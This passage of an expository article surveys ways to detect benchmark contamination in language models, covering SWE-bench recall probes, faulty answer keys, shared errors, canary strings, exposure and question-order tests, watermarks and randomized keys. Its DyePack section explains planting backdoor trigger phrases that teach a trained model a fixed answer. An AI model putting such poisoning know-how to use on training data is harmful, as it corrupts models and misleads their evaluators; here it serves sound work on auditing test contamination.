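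For every task, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the hidden tests. It had up to 15 turns per conversation, could change its approach along the way, and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained and graded the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that they published.

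All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID from the web framework Django and a hint that the software should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, which stop the login if either the username or the password is missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a brief description of a task from the astronomy library Astropy. It named the file and method, quoted a programmer's comment ("Structured ndarray gets viewed as a mixin unless already a valid mixin class") and reproduced the four lines of code below it, which the gold patch removes.
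- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task. It described the problem, a rule that let usernames end with a line break, and gave the corrected rule and the exact line numbers of the change.

Gemini's reply is the strongest evidence of the three. The ID consists of the project's name and a number, so Gemini could not have worked out the bug or its location from it. GPT-5.2 had a useful hint, and a programmer might well check for a missing password as well as a missing username. Claude's quotation is too specific to be a guess, but the comment and the four lines were in Astropy before the fix, and Claude would have been able to read them in the normal test. They are therefore better evidence that Claude had seen the old code than that it had seen the fix.

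The models may have learned these details from the public history of Django and Astropy rather than from copies of the benchmark. The difference matters little for showing that a model has seen the answer, because SWE-bench took its gold patches from that history.

The second judge was necessary because a model can repeat what its questioner tells it. Cooper and colleagues found that when they asked an assistant version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages, it copied seen and unseen text at the same rate. A persistent search can also elicit text that the model never saw in training. Using an automated search for a short prompt that elicits a chosen sentence, they got Llama 2 13B to produce both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. GPT-5 searched less powerfully, by asking questions in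 ordinary language, but it also had the answer and could keep trying.

OpenAI did not report a run on tasks that the three models could not have seen. The closest it came to a control was running the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. It found significantly fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This makes it less likely that persistent questioning alone explains the strong cases. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro at the time, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because of faulty descriptions and tests, not contamination. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

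The audit also gives no figure for how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives one for four other models. Human experts gave each model the task ID and a few general points from the description, then revealed more specific points round by round. The model never saw the project's files, the gold patch or the tests. The experts found that, on more than 65% of tasks, each model gave task-specific information that was not in the prompt, and on more than 18% it gave parts of the patch or the tests. The second figure is more persuasive because the first includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows a project well can often do from a description of the bug.

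### Naming the faulty file

It is therefore worth measuring how often a model can name the file without remembering the task. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only a project's name and a description of the problem, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 76% on SWE-bench Verified. Some descriptions give the file away because they contain file paths or import statements. When those tasks were excluded, o3 scored 70%.

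In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the models to write them again, given the problem description, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's code also appeared in the official version. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, 34.9%.

Neither result means much alone, because competent programmers who know a library would also find many of the files and write some of the same code. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated both experiments on other sets of tasks.

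| Tasks | Correct file, o3 (no path in description) | Five-token overlap, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks from SWE-bench | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer problems in the same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 47% | 13.9% |
| RefactorBench (reorganizing Python code) | 42% | 18.1% |
| Tasks in the language C# | 18% | 16.4% |

The file-naming results could partly reflect inference rather than recall. For example, if a description complains about the class `RidgeClassifierCV` in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a model that knows how the library is organized can probably name the file without having seen the complaint. SWE-bench Verified favours this kind of inference because OpenAI built it by having experts discard tasks with unclear descriptions. Clearer descriptions could partly explain why models name files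 more accurately on it than on the rest of SWE-bench. RefactorBench is a poor comparison because its descriptions give a model less to infer from, averaging about 15 tokens against 451 in SWE-bench Verified.

The overlap results are harder to explain without memory. Newer problems come from the same projects, with the same coding habits, yet Claude's overlap on them was about half as high as on the older ones and no greater than on RefactorBench. Clear problem descriptions are unlikely to explain this difference, because they seldom determine the wording of an entire function. However, the newer problems are imperfect controls, because some may predate the models' training cutoffs even though most arose after the original SWE-bench collection. The pattern also varies between models, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a higher overlap on the C# tasks (11.5%) than on SWE-bench Verified (8.3%).

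A fix often changes only a few lines of a function, so a model's output could overlap heavily with the repaired version because the model remembers the old, faulty one. To check for this, Liang and colleagues compared each output with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' code was slightly closer to the repaired version. On the newer problems, most models' code was closer to the faulty one, although the models had read a description of the fault in both tests. The differences were only a few percentage points, but they suggest some exposure to the fixes themselves.

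Liang and colleagues also ran a prefix-completion test on code. They gave each model the lines just before a change, without the problem description, and asked it to continue. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini matched at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% of tasks, the lowest share of any model tested, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%, the highest. The researchers did not report this test for the comparison projects, so it is unclear how many of the matches were short or conventional code that a good programmer would have written without seeing the answer.

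### From exposure to use

The experiments on code, like prefix-completion tests, make models rely on memory. In the file-naming experiment, the model cannot search the project, which it would normally do, and OpenAI's questioner asked the model directly what it remembered. A model that succeeds under these conditions may still solve the same tasks by reasoning when it has the code.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring use by disguising the projects. They reworded the descriptions, renamed and reordered parts of the code, and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that four models solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, but the models did about as well as before on tasks newer than they were. The models evidently benefited from familiarity with the original projects, but the experiment does not distinguish this familiarity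 from memory of particular fixes.

Recall and reasoning can also contribute to the same patch. In the Django task, GPT-5.2 put the two lines it remembered in the wrong place, although OpenAI describes its answer as the exact gold patch. In the gold patch, Django first looks for the username under an alternative field, such as an email address, and then checks whether it is missing. GPT-5.2 put the check first, which would lock out people who log in with such a field. In the normal test, it could have read the surrounding code, noticed the problem and moved the lines. Its patch would then have matched the gold patch exactly, and a reader could not have told from the patch which part the model had remembered and which it had worked out.

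## What do shared errors and arbitrary details reveal?

Recall is easier to recognize when the answer key is wrong, because good reasoning should lead a model away from the key's answer. Suppose a strong model that has never seen a four-option question answers it correctly 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, while a model that recalls the key always gives the key's answer. If the key is right, the model that recalls it is only about 1.1 times as likely to match it as the model that has never seen the question (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9). If the key is wrong, the model that has never seen the question has about a 3.3% chance of matching it (0.1/3), and the ratio is 30.

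A match with a faulty key is also evidence of use, because the model gave the stored answer in the test itself. The model may still have been able to find the right answer. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on tasks such as four-digit addition, using examples that included some wrong answers. Even after the models had memorized the wrong answers perfectly, their internal activity showed that they were still computing the correct ones.

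### Faulty answer keys

Few studies have used faulty answer keys as evidence of recall. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject, and the researchers estimate from this sample that 6.49% of all the questions are faulty. In the seven subjects with the most faults, they compared how often models matched the original key on faulty and sound questions. Models generally matched it less often on the faulty ones. In professional law and formal logic, though, they matched it about as often or more often on the faulty ones, which Gema and colleagues say "may be evidence of memorisation".

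Their own counts make this doubtful, because the comparison pools several kinds of fault.

| Subject (100 questions each) | Faulty | Wrong key | No correct option | Several correct options | Unclear question or options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Most of the faulty questions in law and logic have several correct options, so a model can match the key by reasoning. In one logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. A model that chose between them at random would match the key half the time. Only three of the 31 faulty questions in these subjects have a wrong key, too few to support a conclusion.

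The virology questions are a better test, and they show little sign of recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the original answer key on 60% of them overall and on 91% of those without errors. If the 100 checked questions are typical of the subject, it matched the key on about 39 of the 43 sound questions and 21 of the 57 faulty ones. A model with no memory of the test could do about as well, because 20 of the faulty questions are merely unclear or have several correct options, and lucky guesses on the others would add a few matches.

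A stronger study would use only questions with wrong keys. Gema and colleagues' estimates imply that MMLU has about 200 of them. How each key went wrong would also matter. Some errors are clerical, as when the source gives B as the answer but MMLU records C, and in those cases nothing about the question makes C attractive. But if the person who wrote the key reasoned wrongly, a model may well make the same mistake without having seen the key.

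Researchers can also build a test that a model can't pass by reasoning from the prompt alone. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes one in which a model reads rows of data labelled by class and then classifies new rows. The researchers removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked about rows from that class. All eight conventional methods scored zero, because a method that learns only from the prompt can't name a class missing from it. The language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. This is very strong evidence of prior knowledge, although some of that knowledge could be general knowledge about flowers and tumours instead of memory of particular rows.

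### Arbitrary requirements in coding tests

In a coding test, the equivalent of a faulty key is a hidden test that requires a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. OpenAI found many of these when it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task from the Python tool pylint is to add support for "type hints", but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that works but gives the function another name would fail.

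GPT-5.2's success on the 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible is hard to interpret because we don't know how many of them a model of similar ability could solve with no exposure to them. A model that programs better than o3 might solve some by reasoning, and OpenAI discusses only one of the tasks in any detail.

That task concerns Django's formsets, which let people edit several database records on one web page. The programmer has to provide a way to stop people from adding new records, and the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." According to OpenAI, the model correctly identified the release as Django 4.1. But the date is weak evidence of recall, because the model named two possible releases and had noticed that its copy of the code was a development version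 of 4.1. GPT-5.2 also treated `edit_only` as a real Django feature that this copy might predate, which is stronger evidence.

A skilled programmer might have guessed the parameter's name. OpenAI says only that the problem statement did not explicitly require the parameter, and the original request, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, contains a strong hint. In it, Graham complained that formsets had no way to create an "edit only" view of objects.

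Programmers who worked from this request did not all choose the same name. Rav (2016), in a mailing-list post with the same title, proposed `can_create`. According to Django's ticket history, Parth Patil took over the work and chose `edit_only`, and a later contributor built on his patch. After Django accepted the change, another developer suggested `can_add`, because Django already had parameters beginning with `can_`. Django's naming habits therefore make the required name less likely, although the wording of the request makes it more likely.

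*How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) measured how often such guesses coincide. Students and professional developers named variables and functions in 47 situations, and the median probability that two people would choose the same name was 6.9%. At that rate, a matching name would have a likelihood ratio of about 14. But the descriptions strongly influenced the choice. When the English description of one situation used the word "benefit", practically everyone put it in the name, while people given the Hebrew description also chose words such as "treat", "gift" and "bonus". The innocent match rate for `edit_only` is therefore probably well above 6.9%. If one programmer in three would choose it, the likelihood ratio is only 3.

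So the name alone is weak evidence, but GPT-5.2's reasoning makes recall a much better explanation than invention. It wondered which release introduced the name, which someone inventing a name would have no reason to do. The model could have learned the name without seeing the benchmark. The release notes for Django 4.1 list `edit_only` and name two functions that accept it. Patil had also published his code, including the parameter, in *GSoC Task 6* (2019), four years before SWE-bench appeared. GPT-5.2 may have remembered the name from such a page and worked out the rest of the patch.

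OpenAI's example has no controls, but other researchers have tested arbitrary details more systematically. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) looks for exact matches between models' predictions and published measurements. It counts only values with at least three significant digits, because shorter numbers can easily match by chance. Atomic weights and boiling points from Wikipedia serve as positive controls, because models have very likely memorized them, and a dataset newer than the models' training serves as a negative control. If the models had been reciting the values in a well-known set of solubility measurements, their errors would have clustered at zero. The errors did not, though approximate recall remains possible.

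### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. For every pair of models on two public leaderboards, it takes the questions that both answered wrongly and calculates how often they gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
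|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The expected rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM accuracy mattered more than company. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two HELM models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

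Some of these "errors" may be correct answers. HELM uses MMLU, which has about 200 questions with wrong answer keys, and two models that both answer one of these correctly appear to share a mistake. A model that is 90% accurate misses about 1,400 questions, and wrong keys could account for up to one in seven of these. Wrong keys would also make accurate models look more alike, because they cause a larger share of those models' apparent errors.

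Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option and averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, and a κ of 1 means complete agreement.

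For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If two models with the same accuracy are both right on 75% of the questions and both wrong on 15%, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, they agree on 84% of all the questions and κ is about 0.54. Unlike Kim and colleagues' measure, κ also rises when two models tend to miss the same questions.

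Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Errors were more similar among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explains little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions.

Newer models seem to share mistakes at least as often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Shared conventions can also produce shared errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which all four models in a panel answered 1900 kJ/mol, while the answer key gave 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity in different units.

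These rates greatly reduce the value of shared errors as evidence of copying. Suppose two models give the same wrong answers to ten four-option questions, as they certainly would if one had copied from the other. If independent errors match one time in three, the likelihood ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If they match 60% of the time, it is (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165. With prior odds of copying of 1 to 10,000, the first ratio raises the odds to about 6 to 1, and the second to only about 1 to 60. At the 74% rate for more accurate models, the ratio falls to about 20. Even these figures assume that the ten matches are independent.

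Shared errors can still be convincing when there are enough of them. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer missed roughly 3,000 of the same questions, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but ordinary misconceptions seem very unlikely to produce such close agreement.

### Other models as a comparison population

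An investigator can use other models to replace the one-in-three assumption with a measured rate for each wrong option. These rates vary widely. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. If 36 of 37 unexposed models choose an option, the likelihood ratio for another model choosing it is about 1.03. If only one does, the ratio is about 37, but an estimate based on one model is very uncertain. Near-unanimity is also a reason to check the answer key for an error.

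The comparison can control for a model's habits, such as favouring the third option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) did this for GPT-4.1 and several Claude models by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions it had missed and counting the matches that remained. The real answers matched somewhat more often than the shuffled ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, with only 12 questions missed in common.

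The other models also have to be of similar ability. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, but the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. An investigator who used the open-weight models to estimate how often two leading models make the same mistakes without copying would therefore get too low a figure, and ordinary shared mistakes would look like copying.

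A comparison population can't solve the problem if its members have seen the same key. Suppose models that memorized the key always follow it, and 5% of unexposed models would choose a particular wrong option that it contains. A match on that option is then 20 times as likely from a model that memorized the key as from an unexposed one. If half of the comparison models have memorized the key, the measured rate rises from 5% to 52.5% and the ratio falls to 1.9. The investigator then mistakes widespread recall for a common error and clears models that memorized the key.

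Older models are less likely to have seen a test, but they are usually weaker too. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's answers to a question in its original wording and in a paraphrase. The same comparison could help when the answer key is wrong. A model with a misconception should choose the wrong option in both versions, whereas a model that chooses it mainly in the original wording has probably memorized the question. The comparison would miss a model that also recognizes the paraphrase, so it is better for the key to contain wrong answers that nobody would reach by a common mistake. Test makers can ensure this by choosing those answers at random.

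## What can canary strings and other planted markers prove?

Test makers who plant a randomly drawn marker know how often a model would produce it by chance, because they decide how many possibilities to draw from. For a rare phrase or a shared mistake, an investigator has to estimate that rate from other people's writing or other models' answers. Publishers had a similar aim when they put invented people in directories and false initials on maps, but an invented name is not a random draw, so the chance of a coincidence was still a matter of judgement.

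### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known marker is the canary string, a unique random string that test makers place in their files. It became popular with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks from 2022, whose creators wanted the same long hexadecimal string to appear in every task file and in any discussion of the benchmark. The system depends on three parties:

1. The test's author pastes the string into every file that holds questions or answers, and people who write about the test add it to their own pages.
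2. Before training a model, the developer searches the training data for the string and discards every document that contains it.
3. After the model's release, an outsider asks it for the string, with web search turned off so that the model can't look it up.

If the model gives the right string, either the filter missed something or the developer never ran one.

Nothing forces developers to filter, and many test makers never plant a string. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, notes that ARC (a set of school science questions), HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU carry no canary. Some newer tests go further than BIG-bench. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) published *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether AI agents discriminate by race and gender, with a canary, a statistic for detecting it and a measured false-positive rate.

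*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 not further trained as an assistant, reproduced the BIG-bench string. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output it too. Her follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5. Published checks of later models are hard to find. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents that included Claude Opus 4.8, embedded canaries in its private tasks but did not check whether the models could reproduce them.

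Blair's follow-up cites Dave Orr, who works on AI products at Google, as confirming that the company does not filter on canaries. Google searches for the contents of the tests instead, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Anthropic does filter on canaries. It says it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench canary, sometimes along with associated documents, from the training data of Claude Opus 4.5. This makes that model's knowledge of the string harder to explain. Perhaps the string survived in a form that an exact search would miss, such as with a line break in the middle. Anthropic found that unusual formatting had let some test documents through its filters.

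Blair considers Google's method weaker because it can miss tests that Google did not think to exclude, as well as online discussions of their answers. Someone who claims direct knowledge of Gemini replied under her post that the method is stronger, because it is designed to remove any text that includes a test question, whether or not the writer added a canary. A search for known questions and a search for canaries can each find text that the other misses, and a developer could easily do both.

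### What reproducing the string proves

A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values. No model will guess the right one by chance, so a model that produces it without looking it up almost certainly trained on a document that contained it.

That document need not contain any test questions. People also put the string in articles about AI evaluation, and other tests have borrowed it. Blair infers from Gemini's answer that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But if Google filters by question text, the filter could remove every question and still leave in articles that mention the canary. Gemini would then probably know the string whether or not Google trained on benchmark data, so the likelihood ratio for Blair's conclusion would be close to 1.

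The evidence that GPT-4 was trained on BIG-bench is stronger because it doesn't depend on the canary string alone. GPT-4-base also reproduced large portions of the code for several of the 19 BIG-bench tasks that the testers tried, including one on simple arithmetic and one based on a well-known set of visual puzzles. OpenAI had already said in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. This does not establish that GPT-4's scores rose as a result, since a model can memorize test answers and barely benefit from them, as BERT did in one of Magar and Schwartz's experiments.

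When many tests share one canary string, a model's ability to reproduce it doesn't show which of them the model was trained on. Some test makers have put the BIG-bench string inside a longer string of their own. Developers who filter out documents containing the original string will then also remove these tests, even if they have never heard of them. A model that reproduces the added characters must have been trained on a document connected with that particular test.

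A model's failure to produce the string proves much less than its success. The model may have seen the string too few times to memorize it, or its training as an assistant may lead it to refuse or to make one up. If half of the models that trained on the string could produce it on request, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.5. Even a perfect filter removes only the documents that contain the string, and a question is often copied without it. Anthropic found rephrased AIME questions and model-generated answers in its data, so it suggests that test authors attach canaries to their questions and that test users attach them to the models' responses. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 refers to the same filtering steps, but Anthropic still suspected that contamination had inflated the model's score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME.

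### Measuring weaker memories

Asking for a string detects only a memory strong enough to produce all of it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a more sensitive measure, called exposure, for investigators who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to text. The investigator ranks every string that the author could have planted, from the most probable to the least, and finds the position of the one actually planted:

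exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Suppose a test maker draws four digits at random and adds the line "The code for this file is 7314" to a test file. There are 10,000 possible codes.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without having seen the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 625 | 4.0 | 1 in 16 |
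| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | Certain |

The chances in the last column are exact. A model that has never seen the file may well give some codes, such as 1234, a higher probability than others, but the planted code was drawn at random, so it is equally likely to have any rank. The probability of reaching an exposure of e or more is therefore 2⁻ᵉ. This calculation requires no assumption about the model, which is a great advantage over the answer-copying indices, whose error rates depend on how well the investigator has modelled the examinees.

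A model that ranks the code tenth would probably give a wrong answer if asked for it, yet only one unexposed model in 1,000 would rank it so high. Nobody could rank all the possible values of a full-length canary, but an investigator can draw 999 new strings of the same form and rank the planted one among them. An unexposed model would again have only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking the planted string first. Despite its name, exposure measures what the model remembers, so a model that trained on the file but retained nothing could easily score close to 0.

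### The order of the questions

The order of the questions in a file can also serve as a marker. If the author shuffled them before publication, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order. A file of five questions has 120 possible orders, and the published one has a 1 in 120 chance of being such a model's favourite. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this idea into a practical test:

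1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive questions, for example 50 blocks of 20.
2. Calculate the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block about 50 times, calculate the same figure for each shuffle, and take the average.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the differences are positive, on average, by more than chance would explain.

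The simplest alternative is to shuffle the whole file many times and count how often a shuffled version is more probable than the published one. This test has an exact false-positive rate, but with 99 shuffles its p-value can't be lower than 1 in 100. Comparing blocks can give far smaller p-values, though the false-positive rate is then only approximately correct.

Oren and colleagues tested how much copying the method would catch by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, with ten test sets planted in them. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but missed the three that appeared once. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme from a model that never saw the test.) In further experiments, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

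They also tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC, was borderline given the number of comparisons. They suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU were not in random order, which could make a model that had not trained on them appear to have memorized them.

If a model assigns a higher probability to a test's questions in their published order than in other orders, that is better evidence of training on the test itself than a canary is, because a forum thread about a benchmark will not list hundreds of its questions in sequence. The method can't detect questions that people have reposted individually or reworded, and it requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders cannot always get. But it takes almost no effort from the test's author. Oren and colleagues ask authors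 to shuffle their questions before release and to say publicly that they did so.

### Planted trigger patterns

Outsiders who can see only a model's answers need a marker that affects those answers. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows one from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants training examples that teach a model to respond in a fixed way to a certain phrase. The name refers to the dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money.

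The test's author writes several trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and randomly assigns an answer option to each. The author adds each phrase to a number of questions and lists the assigned option as their official answer, whether it is right or wrong. A model trained on the file tends to learn that the phrase goes with the option. After release, the investigator asks a model the marked questions and notes which option it chooses most often for each phrase. If this is the assigned option, the trigger counts as activated.

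A single trigger is weak evidence. A model that always chooses A when it is unsure will match a random assignment among ten options 10% of the time. With several triggers, the number that an unexposed model activates follows a binomial distribution. For eight triggers and ten options, the probability of activating at least seven is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.4 million. This figure is exact for the same reason as in the example of the four-digit code. The model may have any habits at all, because the author assigned the options without regard to them.

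Cheng and colleagues tried the method on five open models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. After one pass through the marked test, four of the models activated all eight triggers and the fifth activated seven. Before training, none had activated more than one. In an earlier demonstration with a single trigger, Llama 2 7B gave the assigned answer to 97.5% of the marked questions after training, up from 9.2%. Training the same model separately on the original questions, without triggers, raised its accuracy on them from 16.1% to 47.5%.

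These were favourable conditions, since the main experiments trained each model only on the test. In normal training, a test is a tiny fraction of the data, and a model might not learn the triggers. Llama 2 7B was also less consistent on a set of open-ended instructions, where the target was an opening sentence such as "I love questions like this!" It activated only four of six triggers, a result an unexposed model would reach 0.13% of the time. The detection rate, unlike the guaranteed false-positive rate, depends on how well the model learns the backdoor.

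This method requires the author to publish a test in which some of the answers are false. In the experiments, the marked questions made up a tenth of the file. An author can add them without replacing any genuine questions, but still has to leave them out of the official score. Anyone who scores a model with the public file without knowing about the triggers will mark some correct answers wrong. If the author identifies the marked questions to prevent this, developers can delete them.

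### Watermarked questions

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, spread the marker across the wording of the whole test. A language model rephrases every question. Before each token, the method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to pick a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary, called the "green list", and makes those tokens more probable. The list keeps changing, so no word is always favoured. One question became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" and 73% of its tokens were green. A version rephrased without the watermark had 47%, close to the half expected by chance.

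To check a model, the investigator shows it the watermarked questions and records the model's most likely next token at each point. An unexposed model should predict green tokens about half the time, and a model that has trained on the questions will predict them slightly more often. This bias is far too small to notice in any single question but becomes clear across a whole test. In one experiment, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. Chance would give 23,500 with a standard deviation of about 108, and the model exceeded this by roughly 1,400, or 13 standard deviations.

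Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and inserted three watermarked tests different numbers of times. The table gives the gain in accuracy and the p-value for each.

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points (0.001) | +3.1 points (0.06) | +5.1 points (0.000002) |
| 8 | +9.5 points (0.000003) | +9.9 points (0.00003) | +10.2 points (below 10⁻¹²) |
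| 16 | +18.2 points (below 10⁻¹²) | +24.9 points (below 10⁻¹²) | +23.5 points (below 10⁻¹²) |

The detection signal and score inflation rose together, so in these experiments the method detected every case in which contamination added about ten points. It was less reliable for small gains on small tests. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on watermarked rephrasings, reports that Sander and colleagues' test failed to detect four copies of a benchmark when the watermark was weaker.

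Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the test. That is a mistake, because this probability also depends on how likely contamination was beforehand. If one model in 1,000 had trained on a certain test, a p-value threshold of 0.001 would flag about as many clean models as contaminated ones, even if it flagged every contaminated one.

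Watermarking rewords every question, and the rewording damages some of them. A small model spoiled a physics problem about force and acceleration that a larger model rephrased correctly. Mathematics and code allow little rewording, which leaves less room for a watermark in the tests where people most want to tell recall from reasoning. The investigator also needs the suspected model's token-by-token predictions, either from its weights or from a developer willing to run the check. The method is weaker if the suspected model divides text into tokens differently from the model that rephrased the questions.

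### Randomized answer keys

Ishida and colleagues (2025) proposed putting the randomness in the answer key. Each question has several equally valid answers, and the author picks one at random as the official answer. The contest problem about the divisors of 2025, for instance, could be changed so that contestants find m + n and then add either 1 or 2, as they prefer. Both 238 and 239 would be correct, and a coin toss would decide which one is the official answer.

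Suppose a test has 100 such questions with two valid answers each. A model that solves every problem but has not seen the key has an expected score of 50%, because reasoning can't reveal how the coin fell. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 points, and the model would score 65 or more by chance only about 0.18% of the time. This holds even if the model always adds 1, because the coin tosses were independent of how it picks between valid answers. A weaker model that has not seen the key is even less likely to score that high.

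The other markers establish that a model trained on some text. A score above the honest limit is also evidence that the model used the stored answers during the test, because it earned that score by matching the key. If a model recalls the official answer to a fraction r of the questions and solves the rest by reasoning, its expected score is r + (1 − r)/2. A score of 65% therefore suggests that it recalled about 30% of the key.

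Smaller amounts of recall are easy to miss. A model that recalled ten of the 100 answers would score 55 on average, but a perfect solver with no access to the key would score at least that about 18% of the time. On a test of 1,000 questions, the same solver would score 55% or higher less than 0.1% of the time. Recall can also go undetected in a weak model, however long the test is. A model that can solve none of the problems but has memorized 45% of the key will score 45% and look like a nearly perfect solver.

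The main drawback is that scores become less precise. Half of a perfect solver's answers count as wrong, and two equally good models can differ by several points on 100 questions because of the coin tosses alone. The author also has to write questions with more than one valid answer, which is simple when the answer is a number but harder when it is a proof or a program. In a multiple-choice test, two of the options would have to be correct.

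### Marking a test that is already public

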